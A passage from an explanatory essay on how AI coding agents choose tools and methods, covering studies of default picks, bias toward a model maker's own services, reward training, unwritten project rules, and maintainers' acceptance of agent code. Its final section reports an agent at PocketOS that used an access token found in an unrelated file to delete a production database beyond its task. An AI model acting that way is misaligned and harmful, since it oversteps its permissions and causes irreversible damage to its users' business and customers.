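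The agent worked on four newly started projects: a web service, a data-processing program, a browser app and a command-line tool. For each project, three Claude models each answered every suitable prompt three times, and the researchers reset the project after every prompt. This produced 2,430 responses. Claude Code itself then read them and identified a main choice in 2,073.

| Kind of tool | Most common pick | Share of identified picks |
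|---|---|---|
| Automated builds and tests | GitHub Actions | 152 of 162 (94%) |
| Payments | Stripe | 64 of 70 (91%) |
| Feature flags | Custom code | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Databases | PostgreSQL | 73 of 125 (58%) |
| User logins | Custom code | 52 of 109 (48%) |
| Caching | Redis | 32 of 77 (42%) |

Feature flags are switches that turn parts of a program on or off, often for some users only. Several companies sell services for managing them, but Claude Code wrote its own code for this in 69% of the responses with an identifiable pick, or 41% of all 135 responses about feature flags. The remaining 55 responses with no identifiable pick included some that asked the user a question first. Custom code was also the most common single pick in the study, with 252 of the 2,073. That comparison favors custom code, which could be picked in any category, over tools like GitHub Actions, which could be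 picked in only one.

The choices were fairly stable across the five wordings, with an average stability of 76%. Repeating an identical prompt three times gave the same tool every time in 73% of cases, so some of the variation between wordings is probably due to chance.

Ong and Vikati also report that the three models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories when JavaScript and Python projects are compared separately. The models agreed less often in the results for individual projects, where they shared a top pick in 38 of 54 combinations of project and category (70%). All three models come from one company and share training data, so a good deal of agreement was likely.

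The study shows what Claude Code does by default, but not whether developers would have chosen differently, because Ong and Vikati didn't ask any. If a developer would have picked GitHub Actions anyway, there is no difference between their choice and Claude Code's. Another weakness is that Claude Code classified its own answers. The researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found about 85% of them accurate. The study also focuses on products, which reflects what Amplifying's customers want to know, and provides little evidence about choices such as whether to copy a list.

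In a later essay, *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong calls training data the biggest cause of these defaults and cites the 76% stability as evidence. But stability only shows that a default is firm. A change in the defaults when the data changes would be better evidence, and Ong and Vikati thought they had found one. Among libraries that connect JavaScript programs to databases, the model Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma, released in 2019, 79% of the time. Opus 4.6 never picked Prisma and always picked Drizzle, released in 2022. The researchers attribute this change to more recent training data.

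Amplifying's follow-up, *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026), makes that explanation doubtful. It gives both models the same training cutoff, August 2025, so something else must have changed, perhaps the mix of data or the later stages of training. The models also don't consistently favour the most established option. The older models that Twist and colleagues tested used Flask, a web library from 2010, in 88% of their web servers and the newer FastAPI in 9%, whereas Opus 4.6 abandoned the older database library completely.

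The follow-up ran the same prompts on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Custom code made up 11% of picks for Sonnet 4.5, 13.7% for Opus 4.6, 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. The change was largest in caching, where Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache and Fable 5 did so in 57% of its caching picks. Less exposure to Redis, the usual caching product, is an unlikely explanation, because Redis dates from 2009 and would still have appeared in the newer models' training data. A more likely reason is that the newer models had become better at writing their own caches.

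Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 agreed 95% of the time on whether to write custom code or use a product, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. They have the same training cutoff, so the date of their training data can't determine every default.

### Products from the model's own maker

Some defaults favour the company that made the model. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 20 programming scenarios, such as sending messages between programs, in which services from several companies would do equally well. It tested ten models with ties to Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and three from companies with no stake in the services. If a Google model used Google's services in 50% of its code and the three unaffiliated models did so in 35% of theirs, the Google model's bias would be 15 percentage points. This comparison keeps a service's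 general popularity from counting as bias.

Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own company's services, of up to 18.8 points. When the models worked as agents and built ten-file projects, the largest bias rose to 39.2 points. Early choices also tended to persist. In the most extreme case, when the first file used the company's own service, 90.3% of the choices in later, unrelated files favoured the same company. This doesn't prove that the first choice caused the later ones, because a model that would have chosen that company anyway could produce the same figure. In either case, the customer would find it harder to change suppliers as the project grew.

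It is unclear why coding agents favor tools that their own developers have bought. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the 2021 model of the same name). Claude Code picked Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, in 63% of the relevant responses, against 13% for Codex (2% in a later Amplifying report). Codex picked Statsig, a feature-flag company that OpenAI had bought, in 27% of responses, and Claude Code never did. Amplifying calls these differences correlational. The Claude model can't have learned its preference from news of the Bun purchase, because its training data ended in August 2025.

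### Rewards that cannot tell two solutions apart

After learning from existing text, a coding model usually goes through *reinforcement learning*. It attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, the copying and in-place versions of the sorting function earn the same reward. In the simplest form of this training, the model's existing preference between them still gets stronger.

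Give each program the model might write a number, its strength, and let the probability of writing it be proportional to e raised to that strength. Each round of training then changes the strengths like this:

change in strength = probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose the model initially tends to sort in place. Its average reward is 0.9 because 90% of its programs pass.

| Program | Probability | Reward | Change in strength |
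|---|---|---|---|
| In-place version | 60% | 1 | 0.6 × 0.1 = +0.06 |
| Copying version | 30% | 1 | 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.03 |
| Broken version | 10% | 0 | 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09 |

The in-place version gains more because the model writes it more often and so is rewarded more often. After one round, its odds against the other working version rise from 2 to 1 to about 2.06 to 1. Over many rounds, a slight habit from the original training data can become a strong one, even though no test rewarded it over the alternative. Real training is far more complicated, and companies can also reward readable code, so the calculation shows only that this can happen.

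There is good evidence that tests miss many violations of task requirements. Yao and colleagues re-examined 4,487 programs that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of their task. Counting these programs as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. If tests in training are similarly incomplete, training rewards many programs that a careful reviewer would reject.

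There is much less evidence that such rewards cause the choices. Yao and colleagues and Lang and colleagues both examined finished models, though Lang and colleagues did compare GPT-5's untidy code to reward hacking. A proper test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other for both passing tests and writing maintainable code, and then compare their default choices.

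### Instructions and tools in the harness

A harness adds its own instructions to the user's request. According to Ong, Claude Code's instructions include "Mimic code style, use existing libraries and utilities, and follow existing patterns." These instructions don't favour any product. An instruction like this would help explain why agents copy what they find in an established project, as the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested nearly always did. Copying suits most maintainers, but not one who is trying to phase out an old pattern, because the agent adds more of it with every request. A new project has no existing code to copy, and Ong argues that the model's training then determines the choice.

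Other harnesses include an instruction to keep changes small. An agent with that instruction may patch one function when the maintainer would have preferred to reorganise three. The request is the same in both cases, but the agent is also following the harness's instructions, which the user may never have read.

The available tools also affect what an AI system chooses. Codex runs on a remote computer with certain languages and tools already installed, and without internet access while it works. Ong suspects this steers it towards what is already installed, but hasn't tested the idea. Amplifying's Fable study gives a clearer example. When asked to add user logins, the agent wrote its own system because Supabase, a hosted service, needed an account and access keys that only a person could create. The user might have been happy to spend five minutes creating them.

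This kind of friction may also explain why coding agents rarely add new libraries to public projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents and found that only 1.3% added a new library. They suggest that agents avoid new libraries because agents often struggle to install them. The study had no matching set of human pull requests, so it is unclear how unusual the figure is.

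It is hard to separate a model's effect on these choices from that of the harness it runs in. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, July 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 with two Chinese models, each in its own company's harness. When asked which language model an app should use, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 answers, while neither Chinese model recommended its own maker when the question was in English. The researchers couldn't see the harnesses' instructions, so either the model or its harness could explain why Claude always recommended Anthropic. Catal and colleagues avoided this problem by running their agents in a harness that didn't belong to any of the companies.

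### What a team knows and has not written down

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that the most important product of programming is the understanding in the programmers' heads, which he called their theory of the program. Programmers who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports, why the part is built that way, and how best to add something new. Naur thought that documentation could never fully convey this theory, because no set of rules can capture the judgement of which similarities matter.

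Naur's main example involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the full code, the documentation and advice from the original team, but in several important cases they proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler, some of which the documentation discussed at length. The original team saw the problem immediately and suggested simpler solutions. Both teams were skilled, so Naur's point applies to people as well as AI. But a human newcomer can build up the theory over months of working with colleagues, whereas a coding agent often starts each session with little more than the files.

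*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a written method can leave out. Claude Code and Codex were asked to reproduce 72 numerical results from a published study of immigration and support for social policy. Both agents matched all the results when they had the study's original code. With only the description of the methods, they almost never matched the exact numbers, although they agreed with the original on direction and statistical significance in 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of cases.

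Many of the misses came from four choices that neither the article nor its supplement described, including how to treat a code that meant "no answer" in the income data and which country to use as the baseline. The agents made defensible guesses, but these differed between runs and changed the number of survey respondents in the analysis by up to about 1,000. Human researchers with the same documents might have guessed no better, so the experiment shows only that the missing knowledge matters.

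The evidence from software is more ambiguous. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people in the same projects. Resolution times varied more between projects for agents, with 1.76 times the variance, and rejections also tended to vary more. Unwritten rules that outsiders can't see would produce this pattern, but so would differing attitudes to AI contributions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Possible reasons include missing context and ordinary bugs.

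### Costs that arrive later

The person who accepts a program has to maintain it, pay its monthly bills and deal with its failures, while the agent's task usually ends when the code works. In the notation used for the photo request, u includes these later responsibilities, but w may not.

In Amplifying's Fable study, Fable 5 wrote 16 caches that run inside the program, and in every case it named Redis as the eventual replacement. A cache of this kind is quick to write and costs nothing to run. But if the business grows and runs several copies of the program, each copy keeps its own cache, and one may show old data after another has updated it. Fable 5 had identified this later problem but left the user to deal with it. Of the 163 pieces of custom code in the study, 53 included the name of a product that could replace them.

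The choice between custom code and a paid service depends on how long the program will last, which someone who types "add feature flags" may not think to mention. Suppose a service costs $30 a month, while a homemade version takes two hours of maintenance every three months, at $60 an hour. Over three years, the service costs $1,080 and maintaining the homemade version costs $1,440. For a prototype that its owner will discard after a month, the service costs $30 and the homemade version needs no maintenance.

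Delegating a task to an agent can limit what a person learns. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% said they did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task. Tests of the finished code measure neither the lost learning nor the extra effort. This explanation fits how people and agents divide the work, but it remains mostly untested, because none of these studies varied whether an agent had to deal with the consequences of its own choices.

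### Do shared defaults repeat the same mismatch?

If AI systems share a default, a person who dislikes it may keep encountering it. How much their defaults overlap depends on the task. Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a more open problem that 73 teams of researchers had already tackled with the same data. Each agent worked on it 20 times. Codex's methods were about as varied as those of the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex.

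Agents can vary widely in general and still share a particular habit. Both agents differed from the people in the same way when choosing which survey questions to combine into a single measure of support. They seem to have used a more uniform set of questions than the human teams, whose selections followed their theories.

Existing code also adds variety. Twist and Zhang found 3,988 different external libraries in the agents' pull requests, which they contrast with the narrow preferences found in earlier tests of models. Much of the variety probably came from the projects, since the agents used libraries often but rarely added one. Shared defaults should matter most in new projects, where agents have no earlier choices to follow.

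Ong and Vikati compared Claude, Kimi and GLM on small projects of this kind. On questions in English, any two of the models picked the same top tool 59% to 63% of the time, and all three did so 47% of the time. GLM repeated its pick in 65% of second runs, Kimi in 70% and Claude in 79%. Switching from GLM to another model therefore changed the answer only slightly more often than asking GLM again.

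Shared defaults don't necessarily cause more mismatches. Suppose 70% of users prefer option A, 30% prefer option B, and nobody says which. If every system picks A, 30% of users get the wrong option. If each system instead picks A 70% of the time at random, the proportion is higher:

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

But a user who prefers B gets it three times in ten in the random case, and never gets it without asking if the shared default is A. If the shared default is B, the 70% of users who prefer A get the wrong option. The Amplifying studies measured only what the systems picked, so their results can't show which of these situations applies.

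The language of the request can also change the default. When Ong and Vikati put the same questions in Chinese, the share of picks that went to Chinese vendors rose from under 2% to between 20% and 31%, depending on the model. Claude changed its top pick in 30% of the translated pairs, Kimi in 47% and GLM in 61%, although rerunning a prompt without translating it also changed the pick in 21%, 30% and 35% of cases, respectively. Switching to a Chinese vendor is often sensible, since Google's service for phone notifications doesn't reach Android phones in mainland China. But a Chinese-speaking developer with customers in Europe could get a service meant for the wrong market. Many of the Chinese answers reduced that risk by giving separate recommendations for domestic and overseas users.

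Defaults might also reinforce themselves. Ong describes a loop in which agents recommend a popular tool, more projects adopt it, and those projects become training data for the next models. Ong hasn't measured this loop, and popularity doesn't guarantee that models will keep choosing a tool. Redis was the top choice for caching in February 2026, but by July Fable 5 was writing its own cache more often than it picked Redis.

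## How often is working code rejected for the way it was written?

Django, a toolkit for building websites, had a bug that made some menus list the same option twice. Programmers considered three fixes, all of which removed the duplicates. Django's maintainers accepted one, soon withdrew it, and settled on another nearly ten years later. When researchers gave the bug to an AI agent, it chose the fix the maintainers had withdrawn, and its code passed every test.

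### Three ways to remove a duplicate

A Django form can show a menu of records from a database, and a programmer can limit the menu to records that meet a condition. In *ForeignKey with m2m filter can duplicate foreign model entries in ModelForm/ModelChoiceField*, a user called mattimustang gave the example of a list of servers that could each belong to several groups. The menu should have shown every server in the chosen groups once, but a server that belonged to two of them appeared twice. To check the condition, Django *joined* the table of servers to the table of group memberships, and a join returns one row for every match. The duplicates could also cause a crash, because Django expected one record when it looked up the selected server but found two.

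| Fix | How it works | What it favours | Where it causes trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| `distinct()` | The database compares whole rows and drops repeats | A very small change to the code | Columns that the database can't compare |
| `dict.fromkeys()` | Python fetches all the rows and keeps one copy of each | The same behaviour with every database | Long lists, and later code that needs a query it can refine |
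| `Exists()` | The database checks whether each record has at least one match | No duplicates in the first place, and no need to compare whole rows | Databases that run such checks slowly |

Wesseling supplied the `distinct()` fix that the maintainers first adopted in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*. A user called urandom then reported in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields* that the PostgreSQL database returned an error if the records had a column for geometric points. Another programmer found a similar problem with long text in Oracle's database. A new version of Django was almost due, so the maintainers withdrew the fix.

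Wesseling next tried removing the duplicates in Python, as `dict.fromkeys()` does, and called this one of the "unclean solutions". The code had to filter the list before showing the menu and check again when the user made a choice. One maintainer objected to looping through all the results.

Years later, a new pull request reopened the question. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pull request's reviewers weighed all three fixes and chose `Exists()`. Websites built with Django use many different databases, and `Exists()` doesn't depend on whether a database can compare every column.

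Yu and colleagues gave the bug to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and it used `distinct()`. The bug is part of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, which scores each solution with the project's own tests. The tests for this bug check that the duplicates are gone, and `distinct()` removes them as long as the database can compare the columns. Years earlier, a maintainer had pointed out that Wesseling's patch had no test for the failure that ruled out the first fix, and Wesseling had replied that such a test was hard to write.

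The agent's choice is close to an ordinary bug, since it would have broken some working websites. But the bug report mentioned neither PostgreSQL nor geometric points, so the fix met every stated requirement. Someone who knew the project's history would have avoided that choice.

Even the reviewers' choice had drawbacks. A contributor to Django's *Admin searches should use distinct, if query involves joins* (2012) had warned that some databases would "choke" on queries of this kind while others would benefit. After the `Exists()` fix came out, Achtemichuk reported in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield* that a menu query on MySQL 5.7 took about 25 seconds to find 21 users among 3.4 million. A maintainer couldn't reproduce the problem on MySQL 8.0, and Achtemichuk went back to the old code.

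In another part of Django, the maintainers changed their minds about which method to use. In *Deleting objects after searching related many to many field crashes the admin*, Patel reported a crash on Django's administration pages. The maintainers fixed it by replacing `distinct()` with `Exists()`, and one of them noted that `distinct()` was "not preferred". About two years later, in *MySQL 8.0 hangs indefinitely when using the admin search*, Lupien described a search that had taken down a company's live system. The query went through 125 million rows, although the database had only 500 members. The maintainers removed the restriction that had caused Patel's crash and returned to `distinct()` for those searches. An agent that had learned "use `Exists()`" from the earlier review would then have been following an outdated rule.

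### Testing agents against a project's unwritten rules

Yu and colleagues call the preference for `Exists()` a *design constraint*, a project's rule about how its code should be built. Projects seldom write these rules down, and tests rarely check them. In April 2026, the researchers published SWE-Shield, a benchmark that measures how often agents break these rules. They built it from human reviewers' comments on past pull requests.

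A language model read the comments in groups of six and extracted each suggestion about design, together with the reviewer's reason. It then compared the code before and after the review to see whether the programmer had adopted each suggestion. A second stage combined suggestions about the same problem into constraints. Each constraint describes a problem, one or more acceptable solutions, and when each solution applies.

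This produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced programmers checked a random sample of 374 and judged 90.4% of them valid. The researchers then matched constraints to issues (bug reports and feature requests). Some came from the review of the issue's own human fix, and others from elsewhere in the project but resembled the changes in that fix. After human annotators removed weak matches, 1,787 constraints remained for 495 issues in six projects.

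Three language models judged whether each agent's patch satisfied a constraint, violated it, or made no change that the constraint applied to. A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" needed at least two votes. Human experts reviewed the verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of the verdicts.

The researchers split the issues into an easier set, where the human fixes changed 13 lines on average, and a harder set, where they changed 198. The first three rows of the table cover the easier set, and the other four cover the harder set.

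| Agent and model | Passed all tests | Satisfied every applicable constraint | Violated at least one | None applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi-K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi-K2 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
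| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |

Between 33% and 50% of patches satisfied every applicable constraint, and 13% to 24% had no applicable constraint. The remaining 36% to 43% violated at least one.

The standard is also strict, because one violation fails a patch and issues have 3.6 constraints on average. If a patch had an independent 80% chance of satisfying each of three constraints, it would satisfy all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). An agent can therefore follow most of a project's rules and still score poorly. The judges' mistakes also accumulate across constraints.

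Passing the tests revealed little about whether a patch followed the constraints. Live-SWE-agent passed the tests with 77.0% of its patches and satisfied the constraints with 42.8%. If the two were unrelated, the share that did both would be about

0.770 × 0.428 ≈ 32.9%

The actual share was 34.6%. Yu and colleagues measured the relationship with Cramér's V, which is based on the difference between the actual numbers and those expected by chance. It ranges from 0, when the two results are unrelated, to 1, when one fully determines the other. The highest value for any agent was 0.12.

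Even that value is compatible with a modest link between passing the tests and satisfying the constraints. It comes from Lingxi, whose patches satisfied the constraints 36% of the time when they passed the tests and 24% when they failed. The other two agents on the easier set showed smaller differences in the same direction. With about 240 patches per agent, chance could explain all three differences. The calculation also groups patches to which no constraint applied with those that violated one, which could hide part of a real relationship.

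The four models tested on the harder set violated 377 different constraints between them, but only 35 of these (9%) were violated by all four. Yu and colleagues describe these 35 as a shared core that current models consistently miss. Most violations therefore seem to depend on the model, so a second model might catch some of the first one's.

The difference between following a project's rule and breaking it can be small. Django has a function that locks a file so that two programs can't change it at once. The project's rule is to catch only the error Python raises when another program already holds the lock. An agent's patch caught every operating-system error, which could hide an unrelated fault.

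### Do agents lack knowledge or ability?

An agent that breaks an unwritten rule may not know the rule, or may know it but be unable to apply it. Yu and colleagues tested this by giving agents the relevant constraints and asking them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell the most for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 37.15% to 30.80%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. No model's share fell below 30%.

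Missing knowledge therefore explains some violations, but supplying it removed only about one in six of Claude's. In one case, an agent was told to reuse the project's existing functions for finding a minimum and maximum. It added them to its patch but didn't make them the first choice, so the patch still sometimes used the agent's own version. After the revisions, every model except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests.

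These results suggest a limit on models' ability, which is relevant to the Codex researchers' criterion of whether a model could have written the better code. But the remaining 30% probably reflects more than inability. The judges disagreed with human experts on about a fifth of the patches checked, and revising a finished patch may be harder than following the rules from the start.

Yu and colleagues found that human programmers also break some of these constraints, in patches that maintainers still merged. If the judges found a violation in 20% of merged human patches (an invented figure), only about 10 of Claude's remaining 30 points would reflect a shortfall compared with people. Running the human patches through the same judges would show the actual difference.

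### What four maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers would accept AI-written code into their projects. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for quality. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

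The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI system had written the patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

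Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would merge its patches for 25%. The adjusted merge rate is

25% ÷ 0.68 ≈ 37%

The gap between tests and maintainers then falls from 35 points to 23. These figures are invented, but METR's actual averages were close, at 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

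The 24 points overstate how often maintainers rejected a patch for its method. They gave a main reason for each rejection, and some patches didn't solve the problem, had bugs that the tests had missed, or broke unrelated code. Only the "code quality" category, which covers verbose code and departures from the project's standards, consists of working code that the maintainer wanted written differently. Counting only main reasons can miss some objections to style, though, because a patch with both a bug and a poor design could appear only under the bug.

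The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches to be faulty. With Claude 4 Opus, many of the earlier test failures became patches rejected only for code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement was mostly in quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models on code quality. As models get better at making code work, method can account for a larger share of rejections, until the models improve at that too.

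An earlier and much smaller study gives more detail about quality. For METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects with high standards. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's own staff reviewed 15 of the patches and considered none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and these had the following problems:

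| Problem | Patches affected, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 |
| Main function missing or incorrect | 1 |

An agent that leaves out tests and documentation has skipped extra work rather than done the task in a different way. In the later study, METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests. The reviewers estimated that the four patches needed 26 minutes of repairs on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours.

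One of the 18 tasks was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji or an accented letter. The human version counts the characters, then goes through the text again until it reaches the end of the piece. The agent's version goes through the text only once, but it uses more memory because it stores the position of every break between characters. It also checks the type of each argument, which the human version doesn't. A maintainer might see those checks as either useful protection or clutter.

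METR cautions that each model in its March tests had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that projects normally run. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept.

The study also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but an even chance of satisfying a maintainer only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. METR considers a large gap well supported, but is less sure that maintainers' acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores. The evidence for that slower rise weakens considerably when the comparison includes only the leading model at each point in time.

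### Maintainers also reject human code

Current maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and would have sent back about 15 of the 47, even though someone with authority over the project had merged every one of them. A reviewer's rejection is therefore weak evidence that an agent has ignored standards the project's maintainers share, since two reviewers of the same project can want different things.

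Most of the rejected human patches were nearly good enough. Maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being ready to merge. Human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them scored at least 80%. METR concludes that personal judgement affects the last stretch before a merge.

This doesn't fully explain the gap for AI patches. METR repeated the analysis with a lower threshold, counting a patch as successful if it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. The AI scores were still about half of those based on the tests, so many patches needed more than a reviewer's finishing touches.

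Some of the 32% may reflect changes over time rather than disagreement between people. The patches were old, and a project's standards can rise, as Django's history with `distinct()` shows. Two maintainers would have to review the same patch at the same time to separate these effects, but the two scikit-learn maintainers in METR's study divided the patches between them.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so the differences could come from the projects, the reviewers or the particular patches.

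The human baseline of 68% is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%. In the invented example above, a baseline of 55% would reduce the gap to about 15 points, and one of 81% would raise it to about 29. The gap remains in either case, but reporting it as 24.2 points overstates how precisely its size is known. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

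### Agents' pull requests in real projects

Acceptance rates look much better outside these experiments. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that programmers created with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 human-written ones by the same people in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the merged requests, 54.9% of the Claude Code ones and 58.5% of the human ones needed no changes.

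Selection and review before submission may partly explain the difference from METR's results. In real projects, programmers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they can inspect the code, ask for changes and discard failures before a maintainer sees anything. METR's maintainers received the agents' first attempts.

Watanabe and colleagues also examined what people changed in the Claude Code requests that needed revision. Bug fixes were the most common, in 47.7% of these requests. People reorganised the code in 27.1% and corrected its style in 23.4%, and one request could fall into several categories. As a share of all merged Claude Code requests, that is

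- 0.451 × 27.1% ≈ 12% for reorganisation
- 0.451 × 23.4% ≈ 11% for style

At most about 23% of merged requests involved changes of these two kinds, since some may have involved both. When requests needed revision, the amount of work was similar for Claude Code and for people. Most outright rejections were due to the project's circumstances, for instance because someone had found another solution or the request was too large.

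More recent comparisons of agents with human authors have found mostly small differences, some of which favour the agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests made by people and five coding agents from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects undid 11.5% of merged human changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Cognition's Devin. The rates for the other three agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

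The agents also had different styles. Comments made up 7.6% of the added lines in the typical change by Claude Code, and none in the typical change by Codex, Devin or a person. Claude Code's programs had more layers of nested instructions, but its pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people. No agent's code needed measurably more follow-up work per line than human code. Agents often differed more from each other than from people, so an average for "AI-written code" can be misleading. People also gave different agents different tasks, which may explain some of the variation.

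*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers a later period, from January 2025 to May 2026. The researchers studied files that describe the servers, networks and permissions a system needs. They looked for design choices that may waste resources or cause trouble later, such as putting everything in a single file or choosing oversized servers. In 2,645 matched pairs of pull requests, agents introduced at least one such choice in 10.4% of cases and people in 10.3%.

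Maintainers nevertheless merged a smaller share of the agents' requests. Requests that openly identified an agent as their author were 8.4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human requests for the same type of change in the same project. The difference within projects was 4.0 points when only traces in the underlying code history revealed the agent. Some maintainers may mark down code because they know an AI system wrote it, although people may also use agents differently when they don't disclose them. The matched pairs cover only six kinds of design choice, so maintainers could have objected to something else.

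Maintainers often leave no record of why they rejected a change. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the ones they had decided on, and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. A project's history with agents predicted the outcome better than almost anything about the code. Projects that had merged few of an agent's other requests accepted 33% of these changes, while projects that had merged most of the agent's other requests accepted 84%.

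The share of deleted lines was still linked to whether a fix was merged when Qi and colleagues compared fixes by the same agent or within the same project. Deleted lines made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones. This fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that experts speed up software by removing work, while models tend to add shortcuts. Maintainers may prefer the experts' approach, but a fix that deletes more may also be easier to review.

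A merge doesn't prove that a maintainer approved of the method, or even noticed it. Qi and colleagues ran 30 of the merged fixes again and found that nine brought no significant improvement or slowed the software. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program handled inputs that the tests didn't cover.

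## When does a different choice of method cause damage?

If a maintainer dislikes how an agent fixed a bug in a pull request, they can send the code back, and if nobody notices the problem until after the merge, the project can usually restore the old version. But agents also work directly on live systems, where they restart servers, change permissions and delete stored data. There the agent's choice can take effect before anyone reviews it, and there may be no old version to restore.

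### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's flagship model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's *staging environment*. This is a test version of the system that should let programmers try changes without affecting the live version, called *production*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post published the next day.

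During a routine task, the agent found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. To do that, it needed a *token*, a string of characters that proves a program has permission to act. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking anyone to confirm.

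PocketOS also lost every backup it could see, except one that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026).

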